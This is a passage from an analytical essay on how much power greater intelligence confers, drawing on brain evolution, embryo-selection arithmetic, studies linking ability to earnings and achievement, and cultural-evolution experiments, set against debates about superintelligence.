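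Being near the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation also doesn't imply being far below the maximum possible. Bostrom's supporters can reasonably reply that it would be an odd coincidence if the two levels were the same, but this could happen without coincidence. Perhaps intelligence in every animal lineage rises until the drawbacks of a better brain stop it, and the stopping points differ. The first lineage whose stopping point lay above the minimum for civilisation would then build one, and it could be close to both that minimum and its own maximum. The long period without growth in brain size fits this explanation better than the idea that civilisation interrupted a continuing rise in intelligence.

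### What a better brain would have cost

The human brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight and uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. For most of human history, people had to find the food to fuel it every day, even during famines. Birth also limits brain size, because a baby's head must pass through its mother's pelvis, and a wider pelvis makes walking upright less efficient.

Larger brains also have longer wiring. Jiang notes that mammalian brains grew several thousandfold in volume over evolution while the timing of their electrical rhythms barely changed, perhaps because a few thick, fast fibres make up for the extra distance. But thick fibres take up a lot of space. Signal speed in insulated fibres is roughly proportional to diameter, so if a brain doubled in width, each long fibre would be twice as long and would have to be twice as thick to deliver its signals on time.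 It would then fill eight times the space. The brain's volume would also have grown eightfold, leaving no room for additional long fibres.

These drawbacks explain why brains didn't keep growing, but not why evolution didn't produce improvements with smaller drawbacks. Biologists have improved the memory of mice by increasing the activity of a single type of receptor. This change looks easy to evolve, yet wild populations don't seem to have it. A likely reason is that more of a mental trait is not always better, even for the task it serves.

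Stronger attention, for example, is not always better. Suppose a berry picker needs five minutes to walk between bushes and, in each minute at a bush, finds about 45% of the berries that are left. They collect the most per hour by leaving each bush after about three minutes. If better concentration kept them there for ten, they would find almost every berry on each bush but collect about 36% fewer per hour. Drugs that increase focus show a similar pattern. In one experiment, the wakefulness drug modafinil improved performance only among people with lower IQs. In another, amphetamines helped weak performers on a word-association test and made strong performers worse.

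A gain in one ability can also reduce another, and at an evolutionary optimum, the harm from any further gain in one trait outweighs the benefit. The psychologist Alexander Luria could find no limit to the memory of a man named Shereshevskii, but Shereshevskii was bad at recognising faces because he remembered each change of expression as if it were a different face. People with large working memories do well on many tests, but they often fail to notice when someone across a noisy room says their name.

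An optimum like this holds only under the conditions that produced it. Selection favoured traits that left more surviving children on an ancestral diet, and skill at proving theorems probably contributed little. Even for humans, some of these constraints have since eased. Food is plentiful in rich countries, and a surgeon can deliver a baby whose head is too large for the birth canal. A machine doesn't have to be born, forage for food or fit its wiring inside a skull, so these constraints don't limit machine intelligence.

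The berry picker's problem is different because it comes from the task, not from biology. A machine would also do badly if it stayed too long at each bush. But a machine could do better than a person by judging more accurately when to leave, so even here the human optimum isn't the best possible performance.

### Room for improvement in human genes

The existing human design may also have room for improvement. Studies of twins and adopted children suggest that, among people who grew up in good conditions, genetic differences account for more than half of the variation in IQ. This influence is spread across thousands of genetic variants that each raise or lower ability by a tiny amount, so researchers add up their estimated effects to form a polygenic score.

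Parents who use in vitro fertilisation could use such a score to choose among their embryos. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, concluded that this would have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. A simple formula gives the expected gain in IQ points:

Gain = 15 × i(n) × √(r²/2)

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and r² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains. The formula halves r² because siblings have only half as much genetic variation as the population. The term i(n) is the average amount by which the best of n random draws exceeds the mean, in standard deviations. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten and 3.24 for a thousand, so the gain grows slowly as embryos are added.

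*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical essay, applies this reasoning to data from siblings. Its author assumed that the current kind of polygenic score could explain at most 14% of the variance within families, though the scores available in 2022 explained only 4.9%. In a simulation of 100,000 families, choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos gained about 6 IQ points. One person's results typically differ by more than that, 8 points, between two tests taken a month apart. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* had given a higher upper bound of 9 points, based on an estimate that common variants explain at least 33% of the variance.

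Scores have since improved. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs*, from a team at King's College London, reports that scores explain at most 11% of the variation in cognitive abilities among unrelated people. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* presents a score that explains 16.4% of the variation on a short reasoning test. The table shows the formula's results for ten embryos if each score works as well between siblings as in the general population.

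| Share of IQ variation explained | Basis | Expected gain from the best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9% | Scores available in 2022 | 3.6 points |
| 11% | King's College London figure | 5.4 points |
| 14% | Upper limit in the critical essay | 6.1 points |
| 16.4% | The newer score | 6.6 points |
| 33% | Gwern's estimate for common variants | 9.4 points |
| 50% | A perfect score, if genes explain half the variation | 11.5 points |

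Most genetic scores predict differences between siblings somewhat less well than differences between unrelated people. Parents' genes also affect the home they provide, so a variant can predict a child's IQ partly because of how the parents behave. That part of the prediction doesn't help in choosing between embryos that will grow up in the same home. Researchers don't fully understand these family effects. In one large British dataset, the direct effects of variants on cognitive ability and their effects through the parents tended to go in opposite directions.

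Larger gains would require many generations of selection. Shulman and Bostrom note that scientists might one day produce eggs and sperm from stem cells, which could greatly amplify the effect of selection. Each round would add less than the one before as selection used up the available variation, so ten rounds would add less than the 115 points expected if every round added 11.5.

In *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014), the physicist Stephen Hsu estimates that about 10,000 genetic variants influence intelligence, and that the rarer version of each usually lowers it. By his calculation, the boldest in this area, a person with the better version of all of them would be about 100 standard deviations above average. He puts the mathematician John von Neumann, whose speed of thought astonished Nobel laureates, at perhaps six.

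The figure of 100 comes from taking the square root of 10,000, which is right if both versions of every variant are equally common. Hsu's evidence suggests they aren't. In his example, the worse version has a frequency of 10%, so an average person carries about 1,000 of them. The standard deviation is then the square root of 1,000, or about 32 variants. Removing all 1,000 would move an average person up by 1,000/32, or about 32 standard deviations. The count of 10,000 is also uncertain, because Hsu acknowledges that he derived it from a signal smaller than the statistical noise.

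After more than 100 generations of selection in maize, the strains bred for high and low oil content differed by about 32 of the original standard deviations. In human intelligence, a difference that large from the average would be far beyond anyone who has ever lived. Breeding has also greatly increased egg laying. Wild hens lay about one egg a month, while farm hens lay almost one a day. But breeders changed these traits step by step and could discard any plants or birds that didn't thrive.

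Hsu's calculation assumes that the effects of variants add up, however many change at once. This is roughly true of differences between ordinary people, as it is for milk yield in cows. But people now alive cover only a small part of the possible range, and almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, so the effects may not add up in the same way beyond the part we can observe.

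Height shows how badly the extrapolation could fail. Hsu found about as many variants for height as for intelligence, so the same arithmetic should apply. A standard deviation of men's height is about 7 centimetres, so a man 32 standard deviations above average would be about four metres tall. His bones and heart would fail long before he reached that height. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, was 2.72 metres tall, about 14 standard deviations above average. He needed leg braces to walk and died at 22.

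Nobody knows whether very high intelligence would cause harm, as Wadlow's height harmed his legs. If most of the harmful variants are recent copying errors that selection has not yet removed, correcting them might do little damage, because they bring no offsetting benefit. In that case every human brain, including von Neumann's, falls short of what the human design could do. Hsu's more modest claim is that there could be people as far beyond von Neumann as he was beyond the average. They would be about 12 standard deviations above average, a little over a third of the range in Hsu's example, so his claim could be true even if the gains shrink well before the end of that range.

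## What differences in ability between people are worth

Researchers have followed hundreds of thousands of people from an ability test in their youth to their jobs, patents and pay decades later. These records are the most direct evidence of what greater intelligence brings, but they include nobody twelve standard deviations above average, because no such person has ever lived. How far they apply to a much more intelligent thinker depends partly on how much of the possible range of intelligence humans cover.

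### The village idiot and Einstein

*My Childhood Role Model*, an essay by Yudkowsky on the site Read the Sequences, draws a scale of intelligence with a mouse and a chimpanzee near the left end and the village idiot and Einstein almost touching a little further along. The line then continues to the right. In everyday life, the two men seem to mark the bottom and top of the scale. Yudkowsky puts them close together because their brains have the same parts, such as a prefrontal cortex and a hippocampus, and differ at most by some minor genetic changes. He adds that a chimpanzee couldn't tell them apart. When he showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be far to the right.

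The diagram measures similarity of brain design, which is a poor guide to similarity of ability. Mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, as a reader of the blog Overcoming Bias pointed out, so the same measure would place them right beside Einstein.

People differ widely in performance. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, collected examples in *The range of human intelligence*. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. The physicist William Shockley found in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the bottom ones. Both comparisons leave out everyone who was never good enough to enter the contest or get the job.

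Machines have also taken a long time to cross the human range in some fields. Chess programs took roughly forty years to go from modest amateur to world champion level, and draughts programs took about as long. If the human range were only a small part of the scale of ability, machines should have crossed it quickly. However, most of these examples are board games, and all predate today's language models.

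In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), Katja Grace argued against the idea that machines will pass from a village idiot's intelligence to Einstein's almost instantly because the two human brains are so similar. She compared brains to rocket cars that look alike, although some reach hundreds of miles per hour and others barely crawl because of faults such as a broken fuel tank. A mechanic could repair a slow one in an afternoon, but engineers took two centuries to get from the first car to a rocket car. Brains may differ in the same way, because selection has not yet removed every harmful mutation. People would then vary in intelligence however hard it was to design a better brain.

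We can't tell from either view how far intelligence could rise above Einstein's. If Grace is right, a genius may be someone whose brain has few faults. The gap between geniuses and other people would then reflect the effect of those faults, so it wouldn't measure what a better design could add. Yudkowsky drew the long line to the right in his diagram without measuring anything, so it doesn't settle the question either. His actual evidence that there is room for improvement is that the brain does some simple things badly. People need their full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper, because the brain evolved for tasks like hunting and arguing over food. He compares Einstein's achievement to building the fastest car ever made out of jelly.

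Grace also expects a great deal of room above the human range, which is compatible with that range being wide. The width matters more for the question of how much power greater intelligence brings. If people cover a large part of the scale, we can learn a lot about the returns to intelligence in general from studies of them, but if they cover only a tiny part, the returns measured in those studies may not hold further up.

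### Does ability stop mattering at the top?

Many people believe that intelligence stops mattering above an IQ of about 120. This is hard to test because nearly all able and exceptionally able people get close to full marks on ordinary tests.

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth got round this by giving the SAT, an American college entrance exam, to children by the age of 13. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) covers more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1% for ability. The researchers sorted them into quarters by score and followed up more than 25 years later. In the top quarter, 13.2% held a patent, compared with 4.8% in the bottom quarter, which was still well above the base rate of about 1%.

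The gap in income was similar, with 10.5% of the top quarter earning enough to be in the top 5% of Americans, compared with 4.8% of the bottom quarter. The bottom quarter's figure is almost exactly what one would expect from people picked at random. But the participants were only in their mid-thirties, before pay peaks in many careers, so they were probably doing better than that figure suggests.

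Part of the difference could have come from higher scorers staying at university longer. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) checked this by grouping 1,586 participants by their highest degree, whether a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate. Within each group, the share with at least one patent or scientific publication rose with the mathematics score from age 13.

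Lubinski and Benbow also report on two groups whose mathematical or verbal scores put them in the top 1 in 10,000. One had 320 members from the same study, and the other had 259 from a talent search at Duke University.

| Accomplishment | Precocious-youth group | Duke group | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 44% | 37% | Under 2% |
| At least one patent | 15% | 9% | 1% |
| Tenure at a research-intensive university | 7.5% | 4.3% | Not given |

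These rates are many times the norm, but most members of both groups had neither a doctorate nor a patent. One member held 43 patents, another advised a US president on national policy, and a third was vice president of a Fortune 500 company. The last two had influence because they rose inside institutions that were already powerful.

According to a reader's comment in the Nature-Nurture-Nietzsche Newsletter, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel objects that 95% of one gifted sample had some form of accelerated schooling, so the researchers were not observing the effects of talent alone. This is a good reason to distrust comparisons between the participants and the general public. It is a weaker reason to distrust comparisons among the participants, because nearly all of them had accelerated schooling, though the highest scorers may have had more of it.

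Larger studies of ordinary people also find no threshold. Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021), in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, used four representative groups in the United States and Britain, totalling 48,558 people. They tested whether intelligence scores predicted later education, work, health and social outcomes better with a curve than with a straight line. The straight line explained between 0.2% and 25.6% of the variation, depending on the outcome, and allowing for a curve added only about 0.1 percentage points on average. They found no level above which higher scores stopped helping, and no sign that higher scores did harm. But a sample of that size should contain only about 66 people more than three standard deviations above average, and one or two more than four above, so a plateau that began at an IQ of 150 would be almost impossible to detect.

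The belief in a threshold probably persists because people judge from their own workplaces. Suppose that ability and success have a correlation of 0.3 in the whole population. (A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.) Within the top 1% for ability, ability varies only about three tenths as much, while luck, health and effort vary as much as they do in the whole population, so the correlation falls to about 0.1. A physics professor could watch colleagues for a whole career without noticing a relationship that weak, even if each extra point of ability added as much to success as it does anywhere else on the scale.

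One would expect greater ability to bring high returns in mathematics. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) traced the careers of people who had competed as teenagers in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000, nearly half of whom won a medal. Each additional point, out of 42, was associated with about 2.6% more mathematics papers and 4.5% more citations. According to Mother Jones' *Too Much of the World's Math Talent Is Going to Waste*, the medallists were also more productive than other people with doctorates in mathematics.

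Winning a medal might itself create opportunities, so the prize rather than the talent could explain the later success. *Talent matters* (2018), an earlier draft by Agarwal and Gaulé, gives evidence that the link between medals and later success reflects underlying talent.

Country of birth also mattered. Contestants from low-income countries went on to publish 34% fewer papers and received 56% fewer citations than equally talented contestants from rich countries. If the effect of each point compounds, the loss in papers is about the same as that expected from scoring 16 points lower. Poor circumstances therefore cancelled out a large difference in talent, even in a subject that needs little more than paper and a library.

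### What an able worker produces

People doing the same job differ more in output when the job is more complex. In 1990, the psychologists John Hunter, Frank Schmidt and Michael Judiesch compared these differences across jobs. In simple jobs, a worker whose output was one standard deviation above average produced about 19% more than the average worker. The difference was 32% in jobs of medium complexity and 48% in the most complex ones.

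Those figures include differences from every cause, such as effort and experience. To find the part that goes with intelligence, we need its correlation with performance. For years, psychologists put this correlation at 0.51. *Intelligence matters more than you think for career success* (2013), by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, described general mental ability as the best predictor of career success. It attributed this mainly to abler people learning faster.

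In 2022, Paul Sackett and colleagues cut the estimated correlation to 0.31. Employers have performance data only for the people they hire, who differ less from one another in ability than applicants do, and this makes the correlation look weaker than it is. Earlier researchers had adjusted for this, but Sackett's team argued that in many studies they had greatly overestimated the effect and so adjusted too much. A 2024 follow-up, using only studies from this century, put the correlation at 0.22.

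The revision greatly lowers the estimated returns to ability. In the most complex jobs, an extra standard deviation of ability would go with 24% more output under the old correlation (0.51 × 48%), 15% under the 2022 figure and 11% under the newest. In the simplest jobs, the 2022 figure gives only 6%. These numbers are rough because most of the studies measured supervisors' ratings rather than output, and the correlation varies with the job. But they fit the idea that difficult jobs leave more headroom for ability than simple ones like packing boxes, which a brilliant person can't do much better than a competent one.

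### Pay, companies and governments

People who do good work don't always gain money or office from it. The best evidence comes from the Nordic countries, where the army tested nearly every young man and tax records show what he later earned.

Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, matched the test scores of 59,000 Swedish men to their wages around the age of 40. Overall, men who earned more had scored higher, but above about €60,000 a year, average ability levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than those just below them.

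They suspected family background and early luck that compounds. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.* describes a simulation by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu that shows how such luck could work. Each simulated person has a level of skill and makes a series of attempts, and each success raises the chance of the next one. When this effect is strong, the people with the most successes have less skill on average than those with somewhat fewer. Highly skilled people would have succeeded anyway, but they are rare, and moderately skilled people are so common that the few with a lucky start fill the top places.

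In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) repeated the analysis with 336,000 Finnish men and found no plateau. The results closely resembled the Swedish ones up to the top tenth of earners, but within that tenth, ability rose faster with earnings instead of levelling off. Among the top 1% of earners, 29% had scored in the highest of the test's nine bands.

Terviö then joined Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg in a larger study, published in 2025, of more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. Its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), reports almost the same result for both countries. The top 1% of earners scored about one standard deviation higher in ability than median earners, and very low scorers were almost absent among them, but some high scorers earned very little.

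Nobody has explained why Sweden differs. Terviö's suggestions include differences in how hard future top earners tried on the test and in how the rich divide their income between wages and capital. The second could matter a great deal, because Bastani and colleagues found in *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets* that ability in Sweden predicts income from capital almost three times as well as it predicts earnings from work. A study of wages alone therefore misses much of what able people gain by investing or owning a company.

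The Swedish scores are also coarse, running only from 1 to 9. About 15% of the men in the sample got an 8 or a 9, according to Wash Park Prophet's *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals* (2023). A man two standard deviations above average and a man four above would both normally get a 9, so the data can't show whether the difference between them is worth anything.

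Money is only one kind of power, and economists have also used the same Swedish tests to study people who run organisations. Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer reported in 2018 that the median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% of the population for cognitive ability, which means several hundred thousand Swedish men scored higher. The median chief executive was in the top 5% on a combination of cognitive ability, personality and height, so the other traits clearly mattered too.

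In 2017, Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues found something similar among Swedish politicians. On average, politicians scored higher than the people they represented, even after allowing for family background, and members of parliament scored higher than local councillors. Voters and parties seem to favour ability, or something that goes with it, but not to pick the most able people available.

One study suggests that a leader can be too intelligent. John Antonakis, Robert House and Dean Simonton (2017) compared the IQ scores of 379 middle managers with colleagues' ratings of their leadership. Ratings rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell. Leaders who are much more intelligent than their colleagues may be hard to follow or seem remote. But the ratings don't measure what the managers achieved, and Brown and colleagues found no comparable downside in their much larger samples.

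### Why the most successful people are rarely the ablest

Even if every bit of extra ability helps, simple arithmetic predicts that the ablest people will not be in charge. So the fact that they aren't doesn't show that intelligence brings little power.

Measure ability and success in standard deviations from the average, and let r be the correlation between them. If both follow a bell curve and the relationship is a straight line, then:

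Expected success = r × ability

With a correlation of 0.3 between ability and success, a person four standard deviations above average in ability is expected to be only 1.2 standard deviations above average in success. That means doing better than about 88% of people, although only one person in 32,000 is as able. The person's actual success could be much higher or lower, because other influences make success vary almost as much among people this able as among people in general. The chance of being more than three standard deviations above average in success is about 3%, which is 22 times the chance for someone picked at random.

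The formula also works in reverse, so a person four standard deviations above average in success is expected to be only 1.2 standard deviations above average in ability. Among a million people, about 32 will be more than four standard deviations above average in ability, and about 32 will be in success. The table shows how many are likely to be in both groups.

| Correlation | Expected success of someone 4 standard deviations up in ability | Expected number in both groups of 32 |
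|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 5 |

If ability and success correlate at 0.3, there is only about a 7% chance that even one person is in both the most able group and the most successful group. Even at 0.8, far higher than anything in these studies, most of the most able people are not among the most successful, because far more people have good ability than extraordinary ability. Some of those with good ability will also have had rich parents, great ambition and a run of luck, which together outweigh a few extra standard deviations of intelligence.

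The Nordic results are close to what the formula predicts. If we place earnings ranks on a bell curve, the top 1% of earners average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation just under 0.4, their expected ability is one standard deviation above average, which is what the researchers found in all three countries. The correlation is enough to explain the modest average score at the top, though the Swedish plateau needs a further explanation.

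### What von Neumann's career can show

People who argue about superintelligence often bring up John von Neumann, whom Hsu placed about six standard deviations above average. He made major contributions to quantum theory, game theory, the atomic bomb and the design of computers. Those who think intelligence brings great power ask what a million copies of him could do, and sceptics reply that he never ruled anything.

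He is a weak example for either side. People chose him because he succeeded, and nobody keeps a list of equally gifted children who died young or spent their lives on a farm. His father was a rich banker who paid for private tutors. Nobody has a test score for him, so any estimate of his ability comes from his work and his colleagues' stories. If the correlation between ability and scientific achievement is 0.5, we would expect a scientist six standard deviations above average in achievement to be only three above average in ability. The stories about his speed of thought are a reason to estimate higher, but they can't support a precise number.

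Von Neumann did have some power. He advised the American military on nuclear weapons and sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission. But he also favoured a preventive attack on the Soviet Union, which the United States never launched. His intelligence gave him access to decision-makers, but the decision remained theirs. His example doesn't show the limit of what intelligence can do, because he had one body, spent most of his time on science and died at 53.

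### Beyond the human range

If success kept rising with intelligence in a straight line, even a weak correlation would be enough for enormous success. At a correlation of 0.3, a thinker 20 standard deviations above the human average in intelligence would be expected to be six standard deviations above average in success, a level that about one person in a billion reaches. But no study has data anywhere near that point, and there are reasons to think success would rise faster than a straight line there, as well as reasons to think it would rise more slowly.

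The value of greater ability could level off where a bottleneck such as a clinical trial limits how fast work can go, or where a task leaves little room to do better, as in simple jobs.

The relationship between test scores and outcomes could also get steeper for machines, because they need not share the limits that all people share. Even the highest scorers in these studies slept every night, had perhaps forty working years and could be in only one place at a time. We can therefore learn something from test scores about the value of better thinking, but almost nothing about the value of thinking a hundred times faster or in a thousand places at once.

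In these studies, salary scales, elections and seniority all restrict how much an able person can gain, whatever that person contributes. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators capture about 2% of the value their innovations create. A study of inventors' incomes would therefore greatly understate how much they changed the world. But people can also easily have large effects without gaining much personal power, since someone seeking control over events would have to capture far more than 2%.

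Differences within a group can also be a poor guide to differences between groups. Suppose a statistician had studied only chimpanzees a few million years ago. The cleverer ones might have eaten a little better and had a few more surviving young, with a correlation of perhaps 0.2. The statistician could not have predicted from those data that a related species would one day farm, build cities and keep chimpanzees in zoos.

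## How species and societies came to dominate others

People keep chimpanzees in zoos, and many writers on AI take this as the clearest evidence that intelligence brings power. According to AISafety.info's *AI can win a conflict against us*, people would defeat all the world's chimpanzees even without outnumbering them, and a superintelligence could defeat people for similar reasons.

An unarmed crowd of people would probably lose a fight against the same number of chimpanzees, which are stronger for their size. Humans dominate chimpanzees because they have guns, vehicles and cages, and hardly anyone who fires a gun could have invented one. If human power comes from better brains, a brain better than ours should bring more of it, but if it comes mostly from inherited inventions, a better brain may bring much less on its own.

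### Better brains or inherited knowledge

In *The cognitive niche* (2010), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that intelligence gave humans an advantage over other species. Plants and animals evolve their defences over many generations, while people can think up a trap, a weapon or a way of removing a poison within one lifetime, long before other species can evolve a response. Pinker also argues that intelligence evolved for a life of using knowledge and depending on other people, so his theory doesn't attribute the human advantage to lone geniuses.

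In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue that reasoning gets too much credit for human success. Humans may be smarter than other creatures, they say, but nobody is nearly smart enough to work out how to survive in even a single habitat. People manage it through cumulative culture, the knowledge and techniques built up over generations that no individual could invent alone.

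The two sides disagree about the same example. Pinker lists the removal of poisons from plants among the achievements of reasoning, while Henrich uses bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide, to argue the opposite. Thorough soaking and toasting make manioc edible. As Richerson and Boyd explain in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* (2020), cyanide does serious long-term harm even in amounts too small to taste. A clever cook who skipped the last steps would save hours of work and notice nothing wrong with the food. The illness would come much later, with no obvious link to the change, so reasoning from experience would lead the cook to drop steps that keep people who copy their elders healthy.

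Explorers have died in places where local people knew how to live. In 1845, Sir John Franklin sailed from Britain to find the Northwest Passage. Ice trapped the expedition for two winters, and all 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. Boyd points out in *Culture* that the Central Inuit had been raising children in the same region for at least 700 years. In 1861, the explorers Burke and Wills starved beside an Australian creek where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The two explorers had been eating flour made from a local fern, but probably without the preparation that stops it from destroying vitamin B1.

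Franklin's case isn't a perfect test, because 129 men needed far more food than the small groups in which the Inuit hunted. Still, neither expedition lacked intelligent people. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen later spent two winters in the area where Franklin's men had died. He learned from the Inuit how to dress and travel, and his crew survived both winters. So an intelligent outsider can learn in two years what took centuries to develop, if there is someone to learn it from.

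The long delay between the first brains as large as ours and the first farms also favours culture as an explanation. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, in *The cultural evolution of technology*, add that until recently, human artefacts weren't obviously more complex than those of animals with limited minds and no culture, such as the ventilated mounds of termites. Human tools differed in how quickly culture could produce and adapt them. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, therefore separate an individual's intelligence from "techne", a wider ability to solve problems using aids such as technology. Human techne has grown enormously, while human intelligence has changed little.

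Grace illustrates the difference by comparing Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American of this century who can order drinks from across the ocean. Modern geniuses live much like their average neighbours. Grace writes that human-level intelligence without a society achieves "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes".

*Through Time and Across Traits* (2026), a review of explanations of human evolution, lists the cultural account as one hypothesis among several. Another is that intelligence grew because people had to form alliances and deceive one another. But the cultural account explains the long delay better than any account in which individual intelligence was enough.

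### Toddlers, apes and totem poles

In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave 16 tasks to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children, who had not yet had much time to absorb human culture. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or judging quantities. Others were social, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze. The children and the chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, getting about 68% right. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% right and the apes about half that. This is what one would expect if the main human advantage is in learning from others.

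We can't conclude much from toddlers matching chimpanzees on these tasks. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average and nearly grown, while the children's brains had years of growth ahead. The tasks may also be too crude to separate species that differ in intelligence. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons performed about as well as the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens.

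Experiments with groups of adults show more directly what shared knowledge adds. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes a 2013 experiment in which Maxime Derex and colleagues put 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The students watched a demonstration, then drew an arrowhead or a fishing net on a computer 15 times. Larger groups improved the designs more often, according to Science News' *Bigger numbers, not better brains, smarten human cultures*.

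Unlike those students, who started with a working design, the 300 students in Derex and Boyd's *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (2015) started with almost nothing. In a 45-minute computer game, they combined six basic resources, up to four at a time, to discover tools. Better tools let them cut logs, which they could use to build a totem pole for a high score. Some students played alone, while others played in groups of six and could see what the rest of their group had discovered and how they had made it. The researchers also ran simple programs that tried combinations at random, either alone or in groups that shared their discoveries.

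| Average score | Alone | In groups of six |
|---|---|---|
| Random programs | 51 | 99 |
| People | 181 | 1,461 |

Only 18% of the people playing alone built a totem pole, compared with 87% of those in groups of six. Sharing discoveries roughly doubled the programs' score but multiplied the people's score by eight. If the benefits of reasoning and sharing had multiplied, people in groups would have scored about seven times as much as a lone program (3.5 × 1.9). They scored 29 times as much, so reasoning and sharing each helped far more when players could do both.

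The random programs were a weak comparison, since any ape searches more sensibly than they do. The groups also had six times as much thinking time in total as the people playing alone. Derex and Boyd claim only that groups can make things too complex for any individual to invent in the same period. They didn't test whether one person with four and a half hours could match six people with 45 minutes each. A machine that thinks six times as fast as a person could do four and a half hours of human thinking in those 45 minutes.

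How well people share knowledge matters as much as how many people there are. When players could see one another's inventions but not the recipes, the average score fell to 654, and none beat the best lone player. Splitting six people into two partly connected groups of three did no harm, and all of them built a totem pole. Derex and Boyd think the separate groups explored more possibilities before copying each other.

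Having more people to learn from doesn't always help. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) reports an experiment in which paper planes flew farther over the generations when each person learned from one earlier maker, but not when they learned from two or four. Too many examples may have overwhelmed people's working memory. But *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes a knot-tying experiment in which people did much better with five models to learn from than with one. If memory is the obstacle, a machine with a larger working memory could learn from far more examples.

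### Why apes don't have libraries

The capacity for culture is itself a cognitive ability, which helps explain why only humans have so much culture. In 1931, the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took an infant chimpanzee called Gua into their home and raised her for nine months alongside their baby son. Gua learned to respond to many spoken requests but never learned to speak. Similarly, a chimpanzee with access to a library would learn nothing from the books. The difference between human and chimpanzee brains therefore still matters, and culture explains why that difference came to have such large effects.

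Skill at learning from others also seems to go with skill at solving problems alone. Wild Sumatran orangutans are more sociable than Bornean ones and so have more chances to learn from each other. Forss, Willems and colleagues tested both species in zoos, where conditions were similar, and found that the Sumatrans were better at solving problems (*Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, 2016). According to *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* (2026), learning from others takes hold only at intermediate levels of ability, because less able agents don't provide reliable examples to copy and very able ones hardly need any.

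A sceptic can use this as another argument against the chimpanzee analogy. Our ancestors may have been only slightly more intelligent than other apes, but just intelligent enough for complex language, which allowed knowledge to accumulate and led to our other advantages. That threshold may be possible to cross only once. A machine more intelligent than people couldn't gain the same advantage by acquiring language again, so it might be a genius but not as far above people as people are above chimpanzees.

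This is a serious objection to extrapolating from apes to humans to machines, but it assumes that human culture is about as good as culture can get. People pass on knowledge through speech and writing, which are slow. Every child has to learn from scratch, and much of what an expert knows dies with them. Copies of an AI system start with everything the original had learned, so machines might gain a large advantage over humans in sharing knowledge, as humans did over other apes.

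Unlike Franklin's crew, who were stranded without local knowledge, a language model also starts with training data that includes a large share of what people have written in every field, more than any person has read. Grace guesses that AI systems will easily beat people at extracting information from this writing. But she notes that people also learn by copying habits and by working with objects that other people designed. A factory's layout, for example, reflects years of problem-solving that even its owner may not be able to explain. However much a machine has read, it lacks this kind of knowledge until someone gives it access to the factory.

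### Chollet and Yudkowsky on brains and civilisations

Chollet argued for an extreme version of the cultural view in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He claimed that most human intelligence lies outside our brains, in books, computers, mathematics and institutions. In his view, a smart human raised in the jungle is "but a hairless ape", and an AI with a superhuman brain, put into a human body in the modern world, would probably achieve no more than a smart person does today. If brains were what mattered, he wrote, people with exceptionally high IQs would take over the world. He also argued that no single AI could build a better one, because building a superhuman AI takes a whole civilisation.

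Yudkowsky answered Chollet point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He mainly asked whether each argument would also prove that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees, even though people have walked on the Moon and the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets. All humans share nearly the same brain design, so we can't infer from the achievements of the ablest people what a different design could do.

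This answers Chollet's claim about people with high IQs, but it is a weaker reply to his claim about culture, because chimpanzees also lack the books and institutions that he considers essential. Yudkowsky's example of AlphaGo Zero is a better reply. Human knowledge of Go is the kind of culture Chollet had in mind, stored in game records and passed from masters to pupils. AlphaGo Zero took three days to reinvent that knowledge alone and become good enough to beat the champions, which no person could do.

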